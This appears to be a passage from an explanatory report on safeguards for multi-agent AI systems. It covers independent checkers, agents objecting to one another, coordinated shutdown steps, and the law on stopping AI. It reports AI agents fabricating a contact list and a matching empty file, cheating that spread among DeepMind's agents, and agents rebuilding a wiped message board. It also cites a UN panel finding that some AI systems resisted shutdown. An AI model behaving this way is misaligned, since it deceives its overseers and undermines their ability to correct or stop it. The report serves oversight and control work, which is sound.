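One preventive measure is to avoid copying a whole system as a unit. Suppose a vendor has five versions each of a scheduler, a forecaster, a checker and a memory file, and one combination makes customers dependent. If the vendor copies a system with that combination, every new customer gets it. If the vendor instead picks each part independently and at random, each new customer has a (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625, chance of getting it. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes in a similar way. However, the vendor can't test all 625 combinations, and an untested one may be worse. The measure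 also doesn't stop a part from spreading if it is useful in every combination.

Another safeguard is to keep a component's success from depending on the success of the whole system, the way a cell's survival depends on the body's. A vendor that earns money only when customers renew the whole package has a reason to make its checker lenient. The furniture firm could buy its checker from another vendor, on a contract that doesn't depend on renewals. The firm shouldn't pay for each fault found, though, or it may get a checker that rejects good work. Separate interests can also create harmful competition, which was one reason cheating spread among DeepMind's agents.

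The third safeguard limits what one generation of agents inherits from the last. Reid and colleagues describe an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Labels recording who created each file, and on what evidence, might have revealed the mistake.

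A firm could also delete agents' notes after each project, or have a person decide which to keep. Agents would then have to relearn useful things, such as which sawmill delivers late. Deleting notes also can't remove habits in the model itself, which probably explains why OpenAI's agents soon replaced their message board after the company wiped it.

### Separation and the power to object

Isolating agents stops them from copying each other's cheating, but it also stops them from warning each other about it or objecting. In July, an agent's veto prevented a deceptive email, though the attack continued. In DeepMind's study, more agents objected than cheated, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

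An invented example shows how much that power could matter. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 2 per cent chance of finding and using a harmful shortcut. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. Suppose also that if the agents can communicate and nothing stops the shortcut from spreading, 14 of them use it, as many as cheated in DeepMind's study. If an objection succeeds, only the first agent uses it.

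| Arrangement | Expected number of agents that use the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Isolated agents | 100 × 0.02 = 2 |
| Agents communicate, and objections have no effect | 0.87 × 14 ≈ 12 |
| Agents communicate, and objections succeed half the time | 0.87 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 14) ≈ 6.5 |
| Agents communicate, and objections succeed nine times in ten | 0.87 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 14) ≈ 2 |

With these figures, communication is as safe as isolation only if objections nearly always work. Isolation is therefore the better choice for tests in which agents don't need to cooperate. When agents do need to cooperate, the firm has to make objections effective, for example by letting any agent pause a shared action until a person has looked at it. An agent could abuse that power to obstruct its rivals, so the firm would also need to record and review the pauses.

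Some designs get part of both benefits. Agents that can't contact each other could still have a channel for reporting problems to people, though it would help only if someone reads the reports. Reid and colleagues also suggest that agents that vote on a decision should give their first answers before they see anyone else's. Lu similarly recommends that the AI systems and people supervising an agent assess a proposed action separately and then compare their findings. Answering separately reduces conformity, but it can't remove mistakes that the models share. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

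These measures help mainly with harm that an individual agent can recognise. If the furniture firm's tools are jointly eliminating benches, the forecasting tool is given only a difficult sales prediction to make, and nothing in that task is objectionable.

### Stopping the whole system

If the other safeguards fail, people need to be able to stop the system, and stopping the agent that seems to be in charge may not be enough. That agent may have delegated work, scheduled orders or started programs that run without it. Stopping it could even trigger new actions, for example if a program reorders timber whenever it stops receiving a regular signal from the purchasing agent.

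Lu sets out a coordinated shutdown for systems under test. Applied to the furniture firm, it would go roughly like this:

1. While the system runs, keep a protected record of every task each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and of the permissions it uses.
2. When someone orders a stop, use the record to find all the related work. Disable anything that the stop itself would trigger, such as the automatic timber order.
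3. Hand over any service that must continue to trusted staff or a trusted replacement program.
4. Stop the agents, cancel their running and pending tasks, and revoke their access to the bank and other tools.
5. Have an independent program check that nothing is still running or able to restart.
6. Before restarting, review the memory files and settings that the agents left behind.

If the record is incomplete, the firm may miss something it needs to stop, or may have to stop unrelated work too. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent a limited lifespan as a backup. If a worker agent expires after an hour unless its supervisor renews it, a forgotten one can't run for long. A shutdown can't bring back money the firm has sent to a supplier, or stop another company's agents from acting on an order they have received.

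According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, a scientific panel advising the United Nations found that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. Perez concludes that the means of stopping an agent should not depend on its cooperation. For example, cutting off an agent's bank access depends less on its cooperation than telling it to stop spending.

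Perez also examined about 1,200 recorded incidents in which AI caused harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of them. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and agents. Two language models classified the incidents, so the proportions are approximate, but they suggest that the problem is not only technical.

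A firm can rehearse a shutdown. Reid and colleagues suggest deliberately making components unavailable or feeding them corrupted data, to learn whether the rest of the system contains the fault or amplifies it. They also suggest testing human reviewers by inserting known errors into the decisions they check, and pausing less important agents when reviewers have more work than they can handle.

They also recommend reserving some decisions for people, so that staff keep the skills to judge the other decisions and to take over if needed. In the earlier example of the loop, stopping any one of the four components cost the furniture firm $40,000 a day, and the directors would accept a loss of $25,000. If practised staff could do half of the components' work by hand, the loss would fall to $20,000, and the directors could once again afford to stop the system. The firm would have to pay for the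 practice every month, even when nothing went wrong.

Someone also has to be responsible for the whole system. Reid and colleagues want each agent to have a named owner, but if the firm's five tools have five owners, each can correctly report that their tool works, and nobody has to explain the missing benches. One person should have access to the records of all the components and the authority to stop them together. OpenAI says it has now made clearer who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

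### Law and standards

Existing law has few rules about stopping systems of this kind. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping AI in only seven. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again.

The European Union goes further than most jurisdictions. Its AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and that organisations using such a system suspend it if they have reason to think it presents certain serious risks. But the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or under what conditions the system may resume. A stop button is also less suited to a system built from several companies' components than to a single machine.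 If a purchasing system's model, payment software and scheduler come from three companies, each company can stop only its own part.

No AI-specific law in the United States gives anyone the power to halt a system that is already running. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress in July 2026 but has not become law. The government can still act by other means, such as the export controls it used on 12 June 2026 to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and it didn't fully restore access to the public one until 1 July. An official order can therefore quickly stop a product that one company controls, but it would be much harder to apply to agents that run on several companies' computers.

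Perez proposes a legal duty to preserve every point at which someone could stop an agentic system. Perez also proposes emergency powers over the computing infrastructure, and access for authorities and independent evaluators to the evidence they would need. The law should also prepare for stops that fail, with backups that don't rely on AI. Perez recognises that a mistaken stop can do harm too.

Technical guidance is developing faster than law, though much of it is voluntary. Joint guidance on using AI agents securely, from the American security agency NSA and partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, stresses monitoring and human oversight. Lu also points to American guidance on responding to incidents during training and testing, and to Australian guidance on securing test environments. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation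 from the American standards agency NIST, was still "sketching the problem space" of how to respond when AI systems fail.

No settled standard exists for testing many agents as one system. Reid and colleagues explain that a group's members and connections may change after the test, that the agents adapt to each other, and that the same starting point can lead to different results, so testers need many expensive runs. They also find that a firm's control weakens as its agents deal with more outsiders. A firm can inspect and stop everything it runs itself. In a marketplace it shares with other companies, it depends on common rules, and on the open internet there may be no authority that can stop the whole system.
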